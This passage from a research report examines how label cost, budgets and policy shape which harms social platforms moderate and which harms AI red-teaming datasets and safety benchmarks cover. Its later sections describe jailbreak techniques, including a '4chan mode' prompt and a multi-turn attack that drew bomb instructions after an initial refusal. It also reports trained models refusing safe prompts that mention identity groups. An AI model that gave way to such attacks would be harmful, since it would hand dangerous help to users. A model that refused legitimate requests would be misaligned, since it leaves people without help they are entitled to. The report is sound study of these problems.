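| Second quarter of 2020 | 95% |
| 2021 | over 97% |

On Instagram, which Facebook owns, the rate rose from 44.5% to 84.2% in one quarter of 2020 (AdExchanger, 2020). The number of hateful posts that Instagram caught rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, credited better automated detection. The pandemic had also disrupted human moderation that quarter. If moderators processed fewer user reports as a result, that alone could have raised the rate, but it can't explain the fourfold rise in posts caught.

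Facebook put a lot of work into hate speech, a harm that is expensive to label. This is consistent with the budget argument, which predicts that such harms get more work as budgets grow. It fits less well with a simple rule that companies work on whatever is cheap to label. But politicians and the public were also pressing Facebook about hate speech throughout these years, and the enforcement figures don't show how much of the work was due to that pressure and how much to a growing budget.

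### What the proactive rate leaves out

The proactive rate covers only posts that a platform acted on, so a post that stays up doesn't lower it. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, software catches 97 of them, and moderators remove 3 more after complaints. The proactive rate is 97%, and 900 posts remain. If the moderators had ignored complaints, the rate would be 100% and 903 posts would remain.

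In 2021, Facebook itself found 97% of the hate speech it removed. Rosen, responding to press coverage of leaked company documents, conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Tonneau and colleagues, leaked documents indicated that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year. Both figures can be right, because the 97% covers only the posts Facebook removed.

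Rosen replied that removal is the wrong thing to count. Facebook also shows doubtful posts to fewer people, and it sets a high bar for automatic removal because a lower one would catch people who describe or condemn hate speech. He preferred prevalence, the share of views that are of hate speech. It had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000.

Prevalence is a better measure because it counts what the platform missed. But companies estimate it by having reviewers label a sample of content, so the figure changes when the labelling changes. This happened even for nudity, which was Zuckerberg's example of an easy category. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, its measured prevalence on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better reviewer training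 and new review workflows.

Facebook had the accounting firm EY audit its enforcement metrics, and EY concluded that the company had calculated them fairly, according to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022). An audit of the calculation can't establish whether the rules cover the things that hurt people.

### Meta's retreat in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would focus proactive detection on illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, demanded more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes required several layers of review. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in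 every ten of those removals may have been wrong.

Meta reports that removals and proactive rates then fell across a range of policy areas. Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) gives the same figure for Facebook and Instagram combined, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Engadget is probably right that the figure covers only Facebook, because EMARKETER also assigns Meta's fake-account total to both apps, and Meta publishes no such total for Instagram. If both of EMARKETER's hateful conduct figures cover only Facebook, removals there fell by 54% in a year.

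Some of that fall came from a rule change. Engadget notes that Meta had rewritten its hate speech policy to allow certain posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Posts that the policy now allows no longer count towards removals or prevalence. Meta's statement that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas is therefore hard to interpret for hate speech, because the old definition might have given a higher figure.

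The price of labels does not easily explain Meta's retreat. By 2025 Meta had years of guidelines and training data, and it was testing language models that it considered better than human reviewers in some policy areas. It said it would continue to find bullying proactively and hide it from teenagers, but would rely more on reports for content shown to adults. Meta could evidently detect enough bullying to make this worthwhile for teenagers, so treating adults differently was a policy choice.

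The retreat also affected a harm that software had been good at finding since 2018. This is the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, with the explanations Meta gave for each change:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
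| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) contains the clearest admission that prevalence rose "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". The company took further steps to limit the rise. The mid-2026 figure is about three times the late-2024 figure, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that increase is real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that reviewer training changed the measure itself.

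Label cost could still have influenced which harms Meta looked for, because categories with unclear labels produce more mistakes. A moderator who can't tell an insult from a joke will sometimes delete the joke, and users complain when their posts are removed. A company trying to avoid such errors will tend to withdraw from those categories first. But Meta kept looking for some harms that are hard to label. In the first quarter of 2025 it sent the US clearing house for child exploitation more than 281,000 reports about inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult soliciting images from a minor. By the fourth quarter the number was over 660,000. Recognising these interactions can require reading a conversation, not just looking at a picture. American law obliges companies to report apparent child exploitation, so severity and legal duty explain which harms Meta kept looking for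 at least as well as label cost does.

Meta's latest figures, which run to June 2026, put precision (the share of removals that were correct) at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The estimate for December 2024 implied 80% to 90%, so precision has improved, though perhaps only slightly. Like the proactive rate, precision doesn't count the harmful posts a platform fails to remove, so a platform that removed only the ten most blatant posts would score 100%.

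The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied threats to American lawmakers and found a jump in racist and gendered abuse after Meta eased moderation. A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog: Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Both can be true, because prevalence is an average over everything users view, and a large increase in abuse aimed at a few hundred politicians would barely change it.

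### What Twitter left online, and what removal would have cost

The audit by Tonneau and colleagues avoids the company's own counts. They began with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, drew a sample of 540,000, had native speakers label it, and checked five months later which tweets had gone. One set of samples covered eight languages, and another covered the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya:

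| | Hate | Scams | Adult content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets found, eight languages | 706 | 147 | 1,269 |
| Gone after five months | 20.4% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Tweets found, four countries | 329 | 192 | 231 |
| Gone after five months | 15.2% | 38.0% | 14.7% |

About 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages were still online. The 20.4% that had disappeared overstates what Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that people deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed 8.6%. Users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample were hardly more likely to be suspended than those who had not (8.4% versus 8.2%). After adjusting for differences between tweets and between their authors, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely, but they found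 no clear difference for hateful tweets.

Twitter removed adult content more often than hate, which looks like the nipple problem again, but the gap depends heavily on Turkish and Arabic. Those two languages account for 504 of the 635 adult tweets that disappeared. Without them, the removal rate is 24% for adult content and 19% for hate, and in the four-country samples the two rates are almost the same. Twitter may therefore have removed adult content about as rarely as hate in much of the world.

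Scams are a stronger contrast, and they count against label cost as the explanation, at least as measured by annotator agreement. They had the lowest kappa but were still much more likely to disappear, whether the team counted only tweets that all three annotators had called scams or any tweet that one of them had. However, the annotators saw only the text. Twitter could see whether an account was new or had sent the same link to thousands of people, and such signals may make a scam cheap for a platform to identify even when an outsider can't recognise one.

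Comparing hateful tweets with each other is more informative, because they all fall under a single policy. If Twitter left hate speech up because it was hard to label, the clearest cases should have been the most likely to disappear. Tonneau and colleagues found no evidence that tweets flagged more confidently by annotators were more likely to disappear, or that calls for violence were, and only 20.0% of the calls for violence disappeared. Popular tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear. The language samples contained only 60 violent tweets, so the audit could have missed a moderate difference, but several tweets openly calling for mass violence stayed up.

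Tonneau and colleagues examined whether Twitter could have done better at a reasonable price. Software alone would not have been enough, because every classifier they tried either missed much of the hate or flagged many posts that were merely offensive. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. The team therefore simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and people review those at the top. Three moderators check each tweet, each working through 100 tweets an hour at $20 an hour for English, so each tweet costs 60 cents to review. The team chose these assumptions to overstate the work involved.

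With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages with staffing data. Preventing 80% would cost about $66 million for English (about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue), about $21 million for German, and about $400 million for all eight languages (7.9% of revenue). The six languages other than English and German account for more than three-quarters of that total. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, because it had more content and weaker classifiers.

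Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. They compare the costs of moderation with the largest possible fines, which are 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act and were €50 million under Germany's law at the time. The simulation supports the claim that moderation was possible, but a maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages not covered by such a law, which they suggest may be because German regulators had fined companies for reporting and procedural failures, not for leaving hate online. The simulation also covers only one day of text and assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears.

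A company that can afford to spend $66 million may still prefer to spend it where each dollar removes more posts, so the feasibility result is compatible with the budget argument. In 2024, hate speech accounted for 31% of manual moderation decisions at X (formerly Twitter), although only about 0.29% of the tweets in the 2022 sample were hateful. If hate speech took up a similar share of decisions in 2022, moderators put a great deal of effort into it while users got very little protection from it, as happens with the costly harm in the two-harm example at moderate budgets. This is only suggestive support for the budget argument, because the company changed owners and cut staff between the 2022 sample and the 2024 figure.

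### Asking users instead of checking posts

An audit like this can count only posts that break a rule. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019, wanted to count bad experiences whether or not a rule applied. He and his colleagues developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), and Instagram ran a survey based on it in the summer of 2021.

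According to Instagram's survey slides (2024), which became public through a court case, the survey covered 22 issues and asked each person about five of them, chosen at random. A typical question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had not happened. Those who reported a recent problem then answered further questions about one such problem, including where it had happened and whether they had felt supported. The survey reached about 238,000 users, according to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* (2023).

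Just over half of respondents (51.6%) reported at least one of their five issues in the previous week. In an email to Zuckerberg in October 2021, Béjar described this as the share of users who had "a bad or harmful experience". That description is too strong, because the 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements, the app crashing, and too few people seeing one's posts.

The same email contained figures for teenagers that were too high. It put the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances at 24.4%, and the share who had felt worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others at 39.4%. Béjar explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that these were percentages of the teenagers who had reported some bad experience, not of all teenagers. The adjusted figures are 13% for unwanted advances and more than a fifth for feeling worse, according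 to the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). In the slides, 54.1% of this age group reported at least one issue, and multiplying the original figures by that share gives 13.2% and 21.3% respectively. Béjar used the 13% figure in his testimony to the US Senate in November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported.

The Journal also reported that 26% of users under 16 recalled a bad experience in the past week from seeing hostility towards someone's race, religion or identity. It contrasted these rates with the very low prevalence that Meta publishes. Much of that contrast is arithmetic, however. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey counts people over a week. If 0.05% of views are of hate speech, as Rosen reported for Facebook, someone who views 600 posts a week has a 26% chance of seeing at least one hateful post:

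1 − (1 − 0.0005)^600 ≈ 0.26

So even if a platform's rules cover every hateful post, it can report a very low prevalence of hate speech while a quarter of its users see some every week. Comparing these two figures alone can't show that the rules miss most of the harm.

Other evidence from the company is better suited to that question. In an internal study from 2018, Facebook users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules. BEEF respondents who had received unwanted advances said 68.6% of those advances came through direct messages, where a measure based on post views is unlikely to help. A teenager can also feel worse about their life after looking at a classmate's holiday photos, which contain nothing for a moderator to label.

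Béjar's own example was a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen", which upset her but broke no rule. He told Zuckerberg that about 1% of users with a bad experience reported it and that the company took down the content in 2% of those cases, so only 0.02% of bad experiences led to a removal. He asked what would follow if enforcement of the rules covered only "a single digit percentage of what is harming people". But he wrote in the email that nobody at the company knew what share of the content that users experienced as harassment or racism broke the rules, and he asked for money to find out. He wanted Instagram to teach users better norms by telling them when their behaviour was unwelcome, and didn't think more content review would solve the problem.

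A Meta spokesman pointed out that the survey was worldwide and gave no precise definition of an unwanted advance. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal (2026). That objection has some force, because people misremember dates and only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey gave their age, so the teenage figures could be too high or too low. But the lack of a definition matters less than it seems, since the recipient is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted. Meta also trusted such surveys enough to act on them. A spokesperson told The Record that the surveys had led to warnings for people about to post an offensive comment and to anonymous notifications of potentially hurtful content.

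Nudity complicates any explanation based on label cost. Claims Journal, citing the same court filing, reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 told Instagram they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. Facebook's software had for years been better at recognising nudity than any other harm. Cheap labels evidently did not prevent this exposure, perhaps because many of the images arrived in private messages or were mild enough that the rules allowed them.

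Instagram had evidence of harms that no rule covered, but it could not connect a survey answer to a particular post. The internal guide to an older survey that ran on both Facebook and Instagram lists making this connection as a goal for the following two years. Without it, engineers can't use the answers to train a classifier, though they can still use them to test changes to the app. Instagram gave the survey both to ordinary users and to a group that had not received that half-year's changes, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about privacy. According to the slides, Instagram made this comparison only for issues that a team was already working on, so in this case existing work determined what Instagram measured.

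### True stories and vaccination

Fact-checking labels also miss some harmful content. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook's fact-checking partners flagged false stories about vaccines, but a story could discourage vaccination without containing anything false for them to flag.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the impact of each kind of story by combining how many people saw it with how much it changed their minds. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

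Flagged falsehoods lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A flagged story lowered intentions more each time someone saw it, but flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, according to CIDRAP's news report on the study (2024). One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million people and had over six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

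The effect of the flagged stories may have been small because flagging worked. Facebook could have shown these stories to fewer people, in which case the 0.05 points measure the effect that remained after moderation, not how dangerous the falsehoods were. If the effect is proportional to views and flagging cut views by 80%, the stories would have lowered intentions by roughly 0.25 points without flagging, about a ninth of the effect of the unflagged stories. A 90% cut would imply 0.5 points. Flagging would have had to prevent almost 98% of views for the two kinds of story to be equally harmful without it. Flagging may also have deterred publishers from posting falsehoods, an effect that can't be calculated from the flagged links.

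The objection therefore seriously weakens the conclusion that Facebook wasted its effort on outright falsehoods. It is a much weaker challenge to the claim that most of the remaining harm came from stories the labelling scheme didn't cover, and that claim matters more for deciding where to spend additional money. It is less clear what that money could achieve, because hiding an accurate story from a mainstream newspaper on the grounds that it might discourage vaccination is much more contentious than flagging a lie about microchips. Jennifer Allen, the lead author, suggested that platforms give priority to reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers, while balancing this against freedom of expression.

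Professional fact-checking also takes time and expertise, so this is not a simple comparison between cheap and expensive labels. A fact-checker can decide whether a claim is true by investigating it, but whether a story puts people off vaccination depends on its readers, so Allen and colleagues had to run experiments. They tested 130 headlines and used the results to predict the effects of the other stories, which made the method affordable but somewhat less accurate. The experiments also measured people's stated intentions, not whether they went on to get vaccinated.

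## What red-teaming and safety training datasets contain

Content moderators judge posts that users have already written, but chatbot developers often need examples of harm before a model has any users. They either pay people to provoke harmful responses or ask another model to write examples. These methods can exclude harms that develop slowly, even before anyone has drawn up a list of categories.

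### How people build a dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, collected 38,961 attacks on its own models. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers chose their own topics. After each message the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Anthropic used the pairs of replies to train a reward model.

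Anthropic gave the workers no definition of "harmful" because it considered the concept complex and subjective. This kept the labels cheap, since nobody had to write a codebook or train annotators to follow it. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At four turns per conversation, that comes to about 38 to 48 cents per comparison, including writing the prompts. But people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

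For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners about how they do red teaming. They searched sites where researchers share datasets and code, found 107 suitable people, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a computer science background. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about red teaming in academia than inside large AI companies.

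Some participants had language models write prompts for a list of risks, while others collected real attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Many used AI judges to label the replies. One had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. One participant chose 22 categories before collecting any data, and another sorted the conversations into six categories afterwards. Choosing categories first makes the labels more consistent, but it can miss harms that nobody thought to list.

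### Categories from content moderation

Many of these lists resemble the rules that companies already used to moderate content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to screen text going into and out of its models. The classifier covers sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three match the subjects of OpenAI's labelling contracts with Sama. Some categories have levels of severity, with a call to kill members of a group ranked above a derogatory stereotype. Quoting hate speech in order to comment on it is acceptable.

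OpenAI shaped the definitions partly so that annotators would agree. The team made the categories overlap as little as possible, met regularly to discuss cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, and then rewrote the instructions. Label cost can affect a category's boundaries in this way. It is harder to say whether label cost affected the choice of the five topics. Markov and colleagues also mention customers who want to reduce "brand risk", and a company could worry about explicit or hateful output whatever the labels cost.

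Some of these labels were expensive because the harm was rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator reading at random would need to go through about 2,500 prompts to find one, and nearly 5,900 to find a hateful threat. OpenAI still collected examples. It used its current classifier to select likely or uncertain cases for labelling, which found up to 22 times as many harmful examples, and had GPT-3 write more. Once the team had an example, though, an annotator could label it by reading a single piece of text, which isn't true of dependence.

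Outside researchers then used OpenAI's classifier to build other datasets. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran it on existing conversations to find adversarial prompts. The practitioner then checked the replies with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and kept only the prompts whose replies it marked as harmful. A chatbot might politely tell a lonely user that it understands them better than their friends do. If neither classifier has a category for encouraging isolation, this method will probably discard the conversation, and a model trained on the resulting dataset won't learn from it.

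Company policies have shaped categories too. To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want" a public model to exhibit. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it favours harms that people readily agree on. Kim and colleagues' annotators disagreed over whether some responses were pitying towards disabled people, and those responses would be unlikely to meet the rule.

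The same kinds of category appear in recent training data for *guard models*, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined one such dataset, CultureGuard, whose categories include self-harm, extremism and sexual content. For their audit, they adapted six categories from a professional association for content moderators because most of the datasets fitted them. The six are hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. An audit using these categories can find that a language has no data on self-harm, but it cannot record a lack of data on harms outside the six, such as dependence.

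### What crowdworkers produced for Anthropic

Reviewers tagged 1,000 of Anthropic's red-team conversations by topic. Ganguli and colleagues drew up the list of tags from research on language-model harms, industry moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Reviewers also used "Other" often, so the list left out a fair amount.

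The "harmless" part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains paired replies to red-team prompts. Developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters. Three concern breaking the law (drugs, theft, and a catch-all for other crimes), and two concern insulting language, one of them racist language. Violence, sexual content, privacy and harmful pranks have a cluster each. The tenth holds prompts that aren't really attacks, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

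None of the clusters is about dependence on a chatbot, withdrawal from friends, gradual loss of skills, or beliefs that drift over months of agreement. The dataset could still contain such prompts, because the clustering method puts every prompt into one of the ten groups and can hide a small topic inside a large one. But the way Anthropic collected the data makes these harms very unlikely to appear. A paid worker who exchanges four messages with a chatbot won't become dependent on it, and couldn't tell which of two replies would contribute to someone else's dependence six months later.

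Hate and discrimination may have ranked highest because a crowdworker can provoke and recognise an offensive remark within minutes, without any expertise. Ease explains this better than annotator agreement does, since Tonneau and colleagues found only moderate agreement on hate speech. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group, and changed the letter and the group each time. Ganguli and colleagues point out that workers paid per task have an incentive to do this. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a few workers' shortcuts could noticeably affect the whole dataset.

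This is fairly direct evidence that the cost of producing examples affects what a dataset contains. The instructions probably also had an effect, because they explicitly asked for obnoxious and offensive output. Some workers still chose difficult topics, such as how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, although Anthropic wasn't sure that they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

The labels also record only which reply is worse, so a preferred reply can still be bad. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% properly declined the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. The dataset has no severity labels either, so a silly prompt about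 alphabet soup counts as much as one about violent crime.

The same team trained three older language models on the dataset. Models trained on only the "helpful" part refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. Those trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every training prompt that named an identity group reduced these mistaken refusals for almost all groups, which suggests that the models had learned to treat the group's name as a sign of harm. It also made the models somewhat less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the counted refusals may be apologies caused by confusion.

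### Old prompts in new datasets

AdvBench, a 2023 set of about 500 harmful items, is widely used to test whether models can resist attacks. Mazeika and colleagues merged the items that asked for essentially the same thing and counted only 58 distinct behaviours, so each appears eight to nine times on average. Counting items therefore greatly overestimates how many harms the set covers, though repetition has some value because a model that refuses one wording may comply with another. A practitioner who had used BeaverTails similarly complained that most of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings.

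Ten of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing datasets. The other twelve count as dataset creators, but at least three of them also drew on older data. Some people had little choice because few datasets existed when they started. Another reason for reuse was that researchers who test a new attack on the same prompts as earlier papers can show whether it works better. This is good scientific practice, but it also means that the categories in a popular dataset can stay in use after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply. Participants rarely questioned the categories, though they sometimes corrected individual labels, and one deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with its treatment of copyright.

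One participant, who had sampled harmful requests from AdvBench, explained why most of his data concerned illegal suggestions:

> "I think this is most important and most straightforward."

Ease of labelling would explain this choice, since a request for help with a crime is easier to recognise than many other harms. So would severity, because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious than illegal activity. His comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a rumour about a celebrity is also harder to check. His treatment of a harm that was severe but hard to label, or mild but easy to label, would be more informative. He may also have ended up with illegal suggestions because AdvBench contained a lot of them.

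Another participant gave poison gas as an example of a severe harm that is hard to label, saying that only a professional can judge whether a model's instructions for making it are accurate. Researchers can still include the request by using a cheaper label, such as whether the model tried to answer. That label will count a useless recipe as a success for the attacker, which is roughly what a third participant meant when he said that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) "aren't always as harmful as they seem". The need for expertise is therefore less of a barrier to including a harm than it seems, at least when the model should clearly refuse the request. Dependence is harder to handle this way, because a chatbot should answer most of the messages that contribute to it.

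Nineteen of the 22 practitioners tested only single-turn exchanges, which consist of one prompt and one reply. These are cheaper to label but miss attacks that work gradually. One of the three practitioners who studied longer conversations found that a model could refuse a direct question about building a bomb but give detailed instructions after several messages that concealed the purpose.

Some datasets contain longer conversations. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 dataset covering ten African languages, includes multi-turn dialogues, but language models wrote them. The 114 companion-app conversations that Nguyen and colleagues coded are real and average about 112 user messages each. They could help a developer test a classifier that detects reliance, but the set is far smaller than Anthropic's collection.

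### A company that considered dependence and left it out

Developers rarely name dependence as a concern and then explain why they aren't working on it, but Korea Telecom's did so for their safety dataset. *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a safe model. It should avoid harmful content, give no specific professional advice on medicine, law or finance, and not pretend to have a body, beliefs or relationships, since this could lead to undue trust or dependency. The developers then dropped the third requirement to concentrate on the two "with potentially greater impact".

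Label cost is a poor explanation for that decision. An annotator can easily see whether a reply claims the AI has a body. Deciding where general information ends and professional advice begins is much harder, and the team struggled with it, yet professional advice accounts for 7,636 of the dataset's 17,278 prompts. Han and colleagues probably believed that the other two requirements mattered more, but they don't estimate the harm from dependence. Doing so would have required the expensive labels that such datasets lack.

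The team did save money on the labels for professional advice. It considered red teaming by experts ideal but "resource-intensive", so it gave crowdworkers detailed categories and examples instead. The crowdworkers scored each reply from 0 to 4 against a template. A good reply had to decline and recommend a professional, and it earned extra points for general information or a warning. Someone with no medical training can apply this template to a question about medication, because they don't need to know the correct advice. But a model can get full marks while withholding advice that would have helped.

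### Gaps between languages

A label that is cheap in English can be expensive in a language with few trained annotators. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, treating each language in a dataset separately, which gave them 25 cases. They checked whether the examples were native, meaning that people had written them in that language, or had come from English:

| Category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
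|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted from English | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted from English | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

The native Hausa and Swahili data doesn't fit well with the claim that researchers focus on harms that are cheap to label. Sexual content is the standard example of a harm that is easy to label, but neither language has any native data on it. Both have several native datasets on hate speech, which takes much more judgement to label. Onuoha and colleagues attribute such differences to the priorities of local researchers. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers responded to a particular election, while French has none despite having far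 more resources. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili data came from Twitter, so the ease of collecting text may also have mattered. But Tonneau and colleagues found more adult content than hate in their eight-language Twitter sample, so a shortage of posts is unlikely to explain the lack of data on sexual content.

Label cost has a clearer effect on quality. UbuntuGuard used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, with one native speaker checking twenty pairs in each language. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 for translation quality. The Hausa ones scored 66.4, below the project's own threshold of 70, but were released anyway. Getting Hausa to the same standard would presumably have cost more. Strain on annotators also matters. At least one team limited how many people read each abusive post, to protect annotators, and so had no agreement figure to report. This precaution is hardest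 to take in languages with few annotators, where each person has to read more.

Models' behaviour shows a related gap. According to research that Onuoha and colleagues summarise, a model from 2023 gave unsafe replies to about 83% of harmful prompts translated into Swahili. By 2026 developers had largely fixed this problem in commercial models, but multi-turn attacks in low-resource languages still succeeded roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that companies fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark. That may be right, but multi-turn attacks are also harder to defend against, so companies could have worked just as hard on them and achieved less.

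### What companies don't publish

AI companies' private training data can differ a lot from what they release. When Anthropic's staff tested their models informally, they found successful attacks that don't appear in the public dataset, such as asking the chatbot to enter "4chan mode". OpenAI trained its moderation classifier partly on real customer traffic but released a sample of web text and model-written text. Markov and colleagues also found that models trained on public datasets did badly on the customer traffic, which usually contained much longer texts. A company with millions of long conversations could build training data on dependence that outsiders would never see. So the absence of such data from public collections is good evidence about what academic researchers can use, but much weaker evidence about what the largest companies train on.

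A list of categories is also a poor measure of how much training each harm gets. Developers can repeat a small category many times during training, or add a lot of data to fix one fault in an existing category. OpenAI added 69,000 examples without changing the number of categories after its classifier began treating harmless mentions of some groups as hateful. Measuring mitigation effort from training data would require knowing how many examples of each harm a company used and how often it trained the model on them.

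## Which harms safety benchmarks and research papers cover

Companies keep most of their training data private, but safety benchmarks and research papers are usually public, so outsiders can count which harms they cover. Several teams have published counts since 2024. None of them recorded what labels cost, and testing is only one part of mitigation, so the counts can't show whether cheap labels decide which harms developers train against. They do show which harms researchers have concentrated on, and two of the teams offer explanations other than label cost for the gaps in coverage.

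### Known risks and pass-or-fail scores

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. The team searched conference papers and preprints for titles or abstracts that mentioned a benchmark along with a word such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They read the results in batches, stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. One member coded each benchmark and a second checked it.

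They found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test risks that researchers had already defined, with test cases fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, such as jailbreaks nobody has tried. Five cover problems that specialists understand but safety testers tend to overlook, and only two look for problems nobody anticipated.

A known risk can still be expensive to label. Researchers have known about dependence on chatbots for years, and it is still one of the most expensive harms to measure. Conversely, a program that keeps altering prompts can find an unknown jailbreak, and a classifier can label the model's reply almost instantly. The 81% figure is therefore very weak evidence about label cost.

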